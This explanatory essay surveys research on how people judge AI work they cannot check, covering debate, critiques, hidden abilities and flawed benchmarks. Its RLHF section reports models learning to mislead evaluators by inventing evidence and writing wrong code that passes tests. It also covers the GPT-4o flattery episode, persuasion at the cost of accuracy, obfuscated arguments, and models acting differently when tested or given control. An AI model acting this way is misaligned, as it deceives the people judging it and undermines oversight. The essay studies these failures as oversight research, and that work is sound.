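*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants did not know how reliable an AI's recommendations were, and gave them more weight the more accurate they believed the AI to be. Participants also still gave some weight to their own first assessment, although the AI was often more accurate. That may be a mistake, but someone who doubts the AI's accuracy and has useful information of their own shouldn't give up their assessment entirely.

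Uncertainty about the AI is a weaker excuse for the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, who had seen its test results and fifty examples of its predictions, and were given its probability for every case. An expert with correct beliefs about the AI could ignore uninformative predictions, so seeing predictions would not make him less accurate on average in any group of cases. But the radiologists did become less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI behaves. Better information about the AI, such as the traffic lights in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial, would help with a mistaken idea.

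Hospitals could also ask radiologists to weigh the AI's predictions less often. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Given how radiologists use the predictions now, most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. If radiologists learned to combine the predictions correctly with their own judgement, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI's help.

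## Judging work that no outside test can settle

Editors, grant committees and company boards can usually rely only on their own opinion when they judge an essay, a research plan, a strategy or a piece of advice. A result may come later, but often only for the plans they approved.

In one case, researchers measured expert opinion of the same kind of research proposal before and after a test. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), specialists in language processing and a language model wrote proposals on the same topics. Other specialists scored all of them without knowing whether a person or the model had written each one. They gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

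In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than a hundred hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal. Reviewers then scored the resulting short papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. Much of the earlier enthusiasm was therefore misplaced. The scores were still the reviewers' opinions, but the reviewers could now base them on experimental results. Newer models may well have better ideas, but reviewers who see only the plan would still have the same difficulty judging them.

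In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people with advanced training in creative writing to compare unlabelled passages by human writers and by AI. These experts strongly preferred the human passages when the model was given only instructions and examples, but preferred the model's passages when it had been further trained on an author's complete works. Because no outside test can settle which passage is better, it is hard to say what it would mean for the experts to be wrong either time, unless a better-qualified reader could show them what they had overlooked.

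### The Cassandra quandary

The psychologists David Dunning and Jeremy Cone found that people pick out worse performers more reliably than better ones. They called this the "Cassandra quandary", after the woman in Greek myth who foretold the future correctly but whom nobody believed.

Dunning described the method in SmartPlanet's *Q&A*. Subjects took a logical reasoning test, then looked at other students' completed tests and estimated how many answers each student had right. They easily identified the student who had about four right out of 20, but they thought a student with a perfect score had only 12 or 13 right. Offering them up to $50 for accurate estimates made no difference, so carelessness probably wasn't the reason.

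Dunning's explanation is that people judge an answer by their own. When a better student gives a correct answer that differs from the judge's, the judge takes it for a mistake. A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each question has five options, the judge has 12 of the 20 right, and he counts another student's answer as correct whenever it matches his own. If everyone's wrong answers are spread evenly over the four wrong options, a student with S correct answers will on average receive

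estimated score = 2 + S/2.

A student with four right gets 4, which is accurate, and a student with all 20 right gets 12. These figures are close to Dunning's, although his subjects may also have used other clues.

In this model the judge gives the perfect student only 12 out of 20 but still ranks him first, because a student with 12 right answers gets only 8. The ranking can reverse if people make the same mistakes. Suppose another student has the same 12 right answers as the judge and also picks the same tempting wrong answer on the other eight questions. The judge will give this student 20 out of 20 and rank him above the perfect student, who still gets 12.

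The evidence for the Cassandra quandary is hard to examine. Dunning's *Vita* (2025) lists no paper by him and Cone among his publications since 2000, and the interview does not say how many people took part or how much their estimates varied. Live Science's *People Aren't Smart Enough for Democracy to Flourish, Scientists Say* reports the same pattern, that people agree on the worst performers but fail to recognise the best. Dunning's *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), a review of research on how people judge expertise, also concludes that most people fail to recognise genius and superior ideas.

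### From students to specialists

Dunning and Cone's subjects judged answers to a logic test, and a specialist judging work in his own field should do better. In the simple model, a judge with 18 answers right would give a perfect student 18 instead of 12. Live Science describes an experiment that supports this, in which students who had done worse on a grammar test graded other students less accurately. The effect should therefore be small on questions that specialists can answer themselves, but return on the questions they get wrong, which is where a machine that knows more would differ from them.

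Knowledge may also help people more in rejecting bad work than in recognising good work. *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), a published talk, discusses experiments in which people judged scientific statements such as "Fat contains more calories than pure alcohol", which is true. People who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. If the same is true of research plans, specialists will be better at catching a bad plan than at spotting an unfamiliar one that would work. The experiments don't test this directly, though, because the statements were about established facts.

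Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts versus Nonexperts*, studied specialists in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Overall, the specialists were less overconfident than non-specialists and more confident in their correct answers. But they were at least as confident in their wrong answers as non-specialists were in theirs. Someone who is confidently wrong will tend to mark down a correct answer that contradicts their own.

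Existing knowledge can also interfere with learning. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Dunning (2011) cites an experiment in which London taxi drivers had to learn routes through an invented district in the middle of the city. They did worse than comparable people because they knew the real streets so well. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves may have had a similar problem when they fell back on familiar strategies.

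Dunning also explains where the effect should be weak. Making free throws in basketball takes good technique, but a person only needs to watch the ball to see whether they go in. People's ratings of their own performance correlate with their actual performance at about 0.47 for athletic tasks, 0.17 for medical ones and 0.04 for managerial skill. These figures are for self-assessment, and managerial skill is hard to measure, but strategy and advice are much closer to management than to free throws.

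Asking more judges helps only under certain conditions. Dunning warns that pooling opinions can mislead an organisation when too few people recognise the best idea. Live Science reports on a simulated election by Mato Nagel, a German sociologist, who assumed that voters could not recognise leadership skills better than their own. The winners were always just slightly better than average.

The best candidate can still win under that assumption. Suppose only 10 of 100 voters can tell which of two strong candidates is better. If the other 90 split evenly, the better candidate wins 55 to 45. He loses if they favour his rival by 51 to 39. A committee can therefore choose correctly even when most of its members can't see the difference, provided they don't lean the wrong way together. Specialists who learned the same principles, however, are likely to lean the wrong way together.

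### Plans for an air conditioner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that people could see every detail of some strategies and still not recognise them as good. He imagines sending the plans for an air conditioner back about a thousand years. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats up and releases its heat outdoors, then lets it expand, which makes it cold enough to absorb heat from the room. People at the time did not know how pressure and temperature are related, so even if they understood every drawing, they would have no reason to expect cold air.

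Yudkowsky calls a system "strongly uncontainable" if it can find strategies of this kind. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The system knows some fact about the world that its judges do not.
2. Its best plan depends on that fact.
3. The judges assess a plan by using what they know to predict its results.
4. They therefore cannot tell from the plan that it will work.
5. They must either reject it or accept it on trust.

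The first premise is very likely true in some cases, since people have discovered many such facts in the last thousand years. The second is less certain. The model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture used mathematics that specialists already knew, and they could soon explain why its construction worked. A developer could also ask a system for the best plan that people can follow, and accept a somewhat worse result. Nobody knows how much worse the result would be, and the difference probably depends on the field.

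The third premise is the weakest, because people can also judge a machine by building it. The medieval builders might have been unable to make a gas-tight compressor, but if they had, they could have felt the cold air. The sender could also have taught them the missing physics, for example that rapidly compressing air in a closed tube can make it hot enough to light tinder. Once they had seen this, they would have found the plans much less absurd.

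Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest where people cannot try a plan, or where a failed trial would do too much harm. A treatment may have side effects that appear only after twenty years. A government may face a particular crisis only once. The most direct test of a plan to give an AI system control of a country's power grid is to hand over control. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky goes further and argues that no plan from a very powerful AI could both save the world from other such systems and be safe for people to check beforehand.

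That conclusion seems too general to establish by argument alone. Engineers learn a great deal about an aircraft from a model in a wind tunnel, and a power company could first let an AI system control an isolated grid in a single town. But a small trial is informative only if the full-scale system will behave the same way, and someone has to judge whether it will. An AI system might also behave differently once it had enough control for its actions to matter.

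People who accept a plan on trust can look at the system's record on tasks they could check. But as with the Go programs, a good average record may not apply to an unfamiliar kind of case. Judges who can't see why a good plan would work also probably can't see why a bad one would fail, so a system that is good at winning approval could get either one accepted.

### Winning approval without being right

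Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects people's ability to judge the answers. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages. The researchers knew the correct results, but the evaluators had only three to ten minutes to judge each answer.

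After training, the model was better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted a larger share of its wrong answers, with increases of about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. On the reading questions, it had begun to invent evidence or select whatever supported its answer. Its programs had become harder to read, and some wrong ones still passed the tests the evaluators thought to try.

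Wen and colleagues then rewarded the model only for answers that were actually correct. It gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, this training did not encourage good explanations, so they were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". Better answers did not earn much more approval, which resembles the Cassandra quandary, although here poor explanations were partly to blame. Specialists with a whole day to check each answer would presumably have done better than evaluators with ten minutes.

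A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, users who tried the update beforehand had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had correctly felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they could not point to a measurement that supported them, and the company launched it anyway. OpenAI thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery.

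*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion directly, in experiments where almost 77,000 people talked to language models about political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

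*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The experts in this comparison were doing the persuading, so the comparison does not show how well an expert listener would resist. It also does not show that the AI was wrong, since a persuasive speaker can be right.

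Being convinced by an answer is even weaker evidence that it is correct when the speaker can convince people of almost anything. Suppose an adviser convinces a judge of 90 percent of its correct answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. If half its answers are correct, an answer that convinces the judge has a 75 percent chance of being correct. If the adviser becomes more persuasive and convinces the judge of 80 percent of its wrong answers, that chance falls to about 53 percent. The judge feels just as convinced as before, but the answer is only slightly more likely to be correct than one picked at random from the adviser's answers.

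### Authors who rejected an AI's answer to their own question

Some experts have rejected polished AI work. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the results and rejected them in both cases studied. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol.

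These judges were unusually well prepared because they had already worked on the questions. The reviewers who were too enthusiastic about AI-written research ideas had seen only proposals, and the evaluators who accepted wrong answers had only minutes to check them. This suggests that experts are harder to mislead when they have done the work themselves, though two cases can't establish it. The agents had also been asked to do research, and nobody had trained them to please these particular authors.

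An author who has his own answer to a question may also undervalue a different answer, as the judges of the logic tests did. The rejections could in principle have been mistakes of this kind, although nothing suggests they were. Other researchers could help to settle this by repeating the experiments, or by comparing the papers without knowing which ones came from the agents.

### Breaking the work into parts

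Researchers have tried several ways to help people judge work they could not judge alone. One is to divide the work into parts that are easier to check. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied this to summaries of whole books, which take many hours to check against the original. A model summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. People could judge each summary by reading only the text it was based on.

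This made training possible without anyone rereading a whole book for every summary. But when people who had read the books rated the final summaries, only about 5 percent matched the average quality of human-written ones. A reader checking one section cannot always tell which details will matter by the end of the book. Similarly, each step of a business strategy can look sensible to the specialist who checks it even if the strategy as a whole targets the wrong market.

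Small chances of error also add up over a long plan. If a plan has 100 independent steps and each has a 99 percent chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is about 37 percent. Checking each step gives confidence in the whole plan only if the checkers are very accurate or the plan can survive a few mistakes.

### Critiques written by AI

A machine can also point out faults to the person judging the work. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries. People who saw its critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who did not.

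McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did the same for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. For naturally occurring mistakes in a model's code, reviewers preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. The AI also reported faults that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real faults.

These results concern errors that people could confirm once they knew where to look. Critiques mainly help people reject bad work, which they already do more reliably than they recognise good work. An expert inclined to reject an unfamiliar but excellent strategy gains nothing from a list of possible faults, and a convincing but imaginary fault could be enough to make the expert reject it. The expert would also need to hear the best case for the strategy.

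### Debate before a less informed judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that provides both. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than they do decides which has won. The hope is that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. Each debater can direct the judge to the weakest point in the other's argument, so the judge does not have to examine everything. If a claim rests on ten others, each of those on ten more, and each of those on another ten, there are 1,000 claims at the bottom, but a debate can follow a single chain of three steps to the one the opponent thinks is false.

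The experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image-recognition program, saw only six pixels of each picture. Two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns choosing those pixels, which raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 percent to 88.9 percent.

Later researchers used questions about stories that the judge could not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters and compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters, and both people and weaker models as judges. The debaters could quote the story to support their claims, and the judge knew the quotations were genuine.

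| Experiment | Comparison | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Michael and colleagues, human judges** | One adviser | 74% | 84% |
| **Khan and colleagues, human judges** | No help | 60% | 88% |
| **Khan and colleagues, AI judges** | No help | 48% | 76% |

These are large gains, but the judges' main disadvantage was that they had not seen the story, and a debater could make up for much of that by quoting the right sentence. An expert may have every document and still be unable to judge a strategy that is beyond his understanding.

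In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with AI judges that had either less information or less ability than the debaters. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser assigned at random to argue for a right or wrong answer. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also beat giving the judge no help. On tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge had the same information but less ability, the advantage over no help was inconsistent or disappeared. Parrish and colleagues had found in 2022 that short debates written by people did not help human judges with hard reading questions.

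In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Debate improved their accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points compared with a single AI adviser, and helped some people who had initially doubted the correct view. But a great deal of evidence on these claims already existed, so the debaters could draw on facts that people had established.

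*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. The researchers gave models Elo ratings and had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. With a gap of 400 points, they estimated that the weaker side would succeed in about 52 percent of debates, but only 9 to 14 percent of the time in the other three games, one of which was finding a deliberate flaw hidden in code. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the games have different rules, but they suggest that supervision gets harder in each game as the gap widens.

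A dishonest debater can also exploit the length of an argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described the obfuscated arguments problem after watching people debate physics questions. Suppose one debater presents an argument with a hundred steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can find the error. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge where the argument fails. The judge can't reject every long argument whose steps all look sound, because many such arguments are correct.

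*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a solution in which one AI breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to find the error. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one. One condition is that the conclusion must not depend on tiny differences in those estimates. The proof is about idealised debaters, and it is unclear how many real arguments about research or strategy meet this condition.

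Developers could also replace the human judge with another AI, but that AI might share the debaters' mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for how capable the models were, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as models improved. An AI judge could repeat the error in the logic-test example by giving full marks to an answer that shares its own mistakes and marking down a better one.

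## Abilities that nobody thought to look for

An expert can judge a machine's answer only after somebody has asked the question. Ophthalmologists often photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but they had no reason to try to identify a patient's sex from the photographs, because it is already in the file. A neural network turned out to be very good at this.

### A patient's sex from a photograph of the eye

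Doctors estimate the risk of heart disease from facts such as age, sex, blood pressure and smoking, and some of these are often missing from the records. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) tested how much of this information a neural network could recover from a retinal photograph. They trained it on images from 284,335 patients without specifying which parts of the eye to use. After each prediction, the training procedure compared the output with the patient's record and adjusted the network's 22 million weights slightly to reduce the error.

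They then tested it on 12,026 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. Its AUC (area under the curve) for predicting sex was 0.97 in both groups, meaning that, given a random man and a random woman, the network would rate the man as more likely to be male 97 percent of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Its estimates of age in the British group were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for someone who always guessed the average age. It did much worse on long-term blood sugar, explaining only 9 percent of the variation between patients.

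The researchers discovered this ability because the records listed each patient's sex, so they could train the network to predict it and count how often it was right. No specialist had to see the difference first. If the records had left out the patient's sex, nobody would have known that the photographs contained this information.

The researchers also made maps of the areas that most influenced each prediction. Ophthalmologists who did not know what the network was predicting looked at 100 images and noted which parts the maps highlighted. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from a smaller network trained separately, which may not have used the same features. They also did not show what about the optic disc indicated a person's sex.

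Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that the result had captivated many ophthalmologists but that nobody had yet replicated it. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues followed in 2021 with *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Their network reached an AUC of 0.93, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. It was right 86.5 percent of the time on UK Biobank photographs but only 78.6 percent of the time on photographs from another source. It relied on the area around the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, whereas a network by Munk and colleagues again relied on the optic disc.

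Some researchers have looked for differences that a person could measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work by the same group, which found that women's optic discs were more oval, that one of the arteries ran closer to the fovea, and that the colours differed slightly. A simple formula using such measurements reached an AUC of about 0.78 among young adults, well above chance but well below the networks. The groups of patients were too different for an exact comparison. People can therefore learn part of what the networks use, but a later paper, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the specific features as elusive.

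### Race from an X-ray

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a widespread but unspoken belief among radiologists that it is almost impossible to identify a patient's race from a medical image. Other researchers had shown that AI systems diagnosed chest X-rays less accurately for some racial groups, even when the systems were given only the image. Gichoya and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could detect race directly. They used patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one.

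Their networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, including images from hospitals whose data was not used in training, and 0.81 on mammograms. The researchers then tested the obvious explanations.

| Possible explanation | What the researchers did | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| **Body build** | Predicted race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| **Disease** | Predicted race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
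| **Disease** | Used only images in which doctors had found nothing wrong | 0.94 |
| **Breast density and age** | Predicted race from these two alone | 0.61 |
| **Bone density** | Removed the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| **Age, sex, disease and build together** | Predicted race from all of them, without the image | 0.65 at most |

Body mass index alone hardly beat guessing, so body build did not explain the networks' success. Removing the brightest areas of the images did not seriously harm their performance, so they were not relying on dense bone. Differences between scanners or hospitals were not the explanation either, because networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital also succeeded. In most cases the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They still performed well after the researchers filtered out the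 broad shapes until the radiologists among them could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.

One reason for doubt is that the method for removing bone may have left some behind. Another is that a network trained on data with an equal mix of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits poorly with the other figures, though balancing the data may have left much less to learn from. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had earlier obtained only 0.66 on chest X-rays of 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues accept that many weak clues together could partly explain the result, and they could not isolate any feature that explained it. They report no experiment in which radiologists tried the same task, so the belief that people can't do it is largely untested.

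*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately, but their predictions of race were much weaker, did not carry over well between institutions, and seemed to depend on other differences between the groups of patients. These results and the chest X-ray results may both be right, because a chest X-ray shows more of the body than a heart scan does, but an ability found with one kind of image may be absent with another.

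Networks' ability to detect sex and race was unusually easy to discover because hospitals record both. A network might be equally good at detecting something that nobody records, but researchers would then have no correct answers to check its predictions against.

### How the set-up changes the score

Even people looking for an ability can miss it if their elicitation (the prompts, tools and effort they use to bring out what a system can do) is poor. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price tried GPT-5.2 on unsolved mathematical problems. It made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make it treat the problem as easier than it was. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each solution, and repeated this until the result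 looked sound.

The best-documented example involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games from the ARC Prize foundation. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a typical person. A program called a harness passes each screen to the model, sends the model's action back to the game, and determines how much the model can remember.

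In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and short notes about them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

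OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize soon measured a similar effect. On 3 September it published results for GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter", which lets a model use its developer's way of managing memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for different amounts of reasoning, four of which appear here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
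|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7 percent score shows how Astra compares with other models under the same conditions, but it understates what Astra can do, because Astra did far better when it kept its reasoning. The 99.9 percent score shows that Astra can play almost all of these games efficiently. It is unlikely to be a lucky run, since Astra scored above 96 percent at every level of effort, but it is not directly comparable with another model's score on the standard harness.

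That comparison nevertheless spread widely. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including its own journalists, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

The second harness mainly preserved what Astra had already worked out, so it would be unfair to say that it played the games for the model. ARC Prize also has a reasonable argument for keeping the standard harness. It expects a truly general system to decide for itself what to write down, and to solve the games with only those notes. Neither score shows how Astra would handle problems without fixed rules or a clear goal, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

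A low score in a test shows only that a model failed with a particular set-up. A high score is better evidence, because the model must have had the ability to achieve it, unless it had seen the answers or found a way to cheat. Models may also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of game levels. ARC Prize's designers had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the machines could solve.

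### Tests that mark correct work wrong

A test can also hide an ability if its answer key is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults in published software. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and it succeeds if the repaired program passes hidden tests that came with the original human repair. When OpenAI helped prepare the set in 2024, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones.

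Many unfair problems remained in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found that at least 59.4 percent had serious flaws that could cause correct repairs to fail. In 35.5 percent, the tests required specific details of the original repair. One test looked for a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that didn't use that name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description had left out, as when a description mentioned one fault but the tests covered three.

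The 59.4 percent amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the whole set. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent. This ceiling may partly explain why the best reported score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. The other 362 problems did not go through the same audit, but they are probably less flawed because o3 could usually solve them.

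Scores could also be too high. The models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions from memory, so they had evidently been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the software's release notes, which mentioned a detail that the hidden tests required. A score of 80.9 percent could therefore understate a model's ability in some respects and overstate it in others.

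OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and later reported that the best models had gone from solving 23.3 percent of the test's public problems to 80.3 percent in eight months. It then audited this test too and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, withdrew its recommendation after finding flaws in about 30 percent of the tasks.

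Mathematicians had similar trouble with FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that experts wrote and checked for the research organisation Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, a review that used AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people checked the problems, Epoch released a corrected version in June that addressed errors in 42 percent of them, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In the hardest group, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed seven. A model that solved all 50 as intended might have lost points on as many as 19. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* says that the corrections raised scores but barely changed the models' ranking.

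Berliner had suspected something similar when his backgammon program disagreed with a textbook, but Epoch went back and checked. A mistake in an answer key matters much more once models solve most of the problems than when they fail nearly all of them, because many of their remaining "errors" may then be correct answers.

A test can also be too easy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's current tasks. The latest model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, had reached at least that level. When a model completes nearly every task, METR has too few failures to estimate its upper limit.

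### Forecasts that came due

Experts have also tried to predict what AI systems would be able to do, and some of those predictions can now be checked. METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on one such project. METR (2025) says that experts disagree considerably even about what follows from measurements of AI's ability to do AI research.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast a wide range of events. Some were subject specialists, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to what later happened. The first three rows are tests of competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and understanding of long passages.

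| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Score reached on MATH** | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| **Score reached on MMLU** | 25% | 7.2% |
| **Score reached on QuALITY** | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| **Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025** | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, and the superforecasters did so by more. Any single result could be bad luck, since things with a probability of 9 percent do happen. If the four outcomes had been independent, the probability of all four happening would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. But they were not independent, because faster progress in language models made all of them more likely. It is therefore fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake about the pace of AI than four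 separate ones.

The specialists and superforecasters overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. The specialists' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the specialists had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. Within AI, Prieto (2023) found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

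Over all 38 questions with known answers, specialists forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The second rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Combining everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but they still did not beat the trend rule.

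A newer panel made a similar mistake, which became clear much sooner. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

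However, this was only five problems out of 15. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve at least five about one time in 20, and the chance that some model does so rises with the number of models that try. The forecast for 2030 still looks far too low, but the size of the error is uncertain.

AI systems may now be as good at forecasting as the people who tried to predict their progress. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters on its test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so AI systems that keep improving are being compared with a fixed human record. The objection is sound, and only a new contest in which humans and AI systems forecast the same questions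 could answer it.

### The Erdős claims of October 2025

People can also credit an AI system with an ability it hasn't shown. For example, Thomas Bloom had to correct the claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, explains that this episode began when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across Problem 339 on Bloom's website and thought it looked too easy to be still unsolved. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. With Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, he then found published solutions to nine more.

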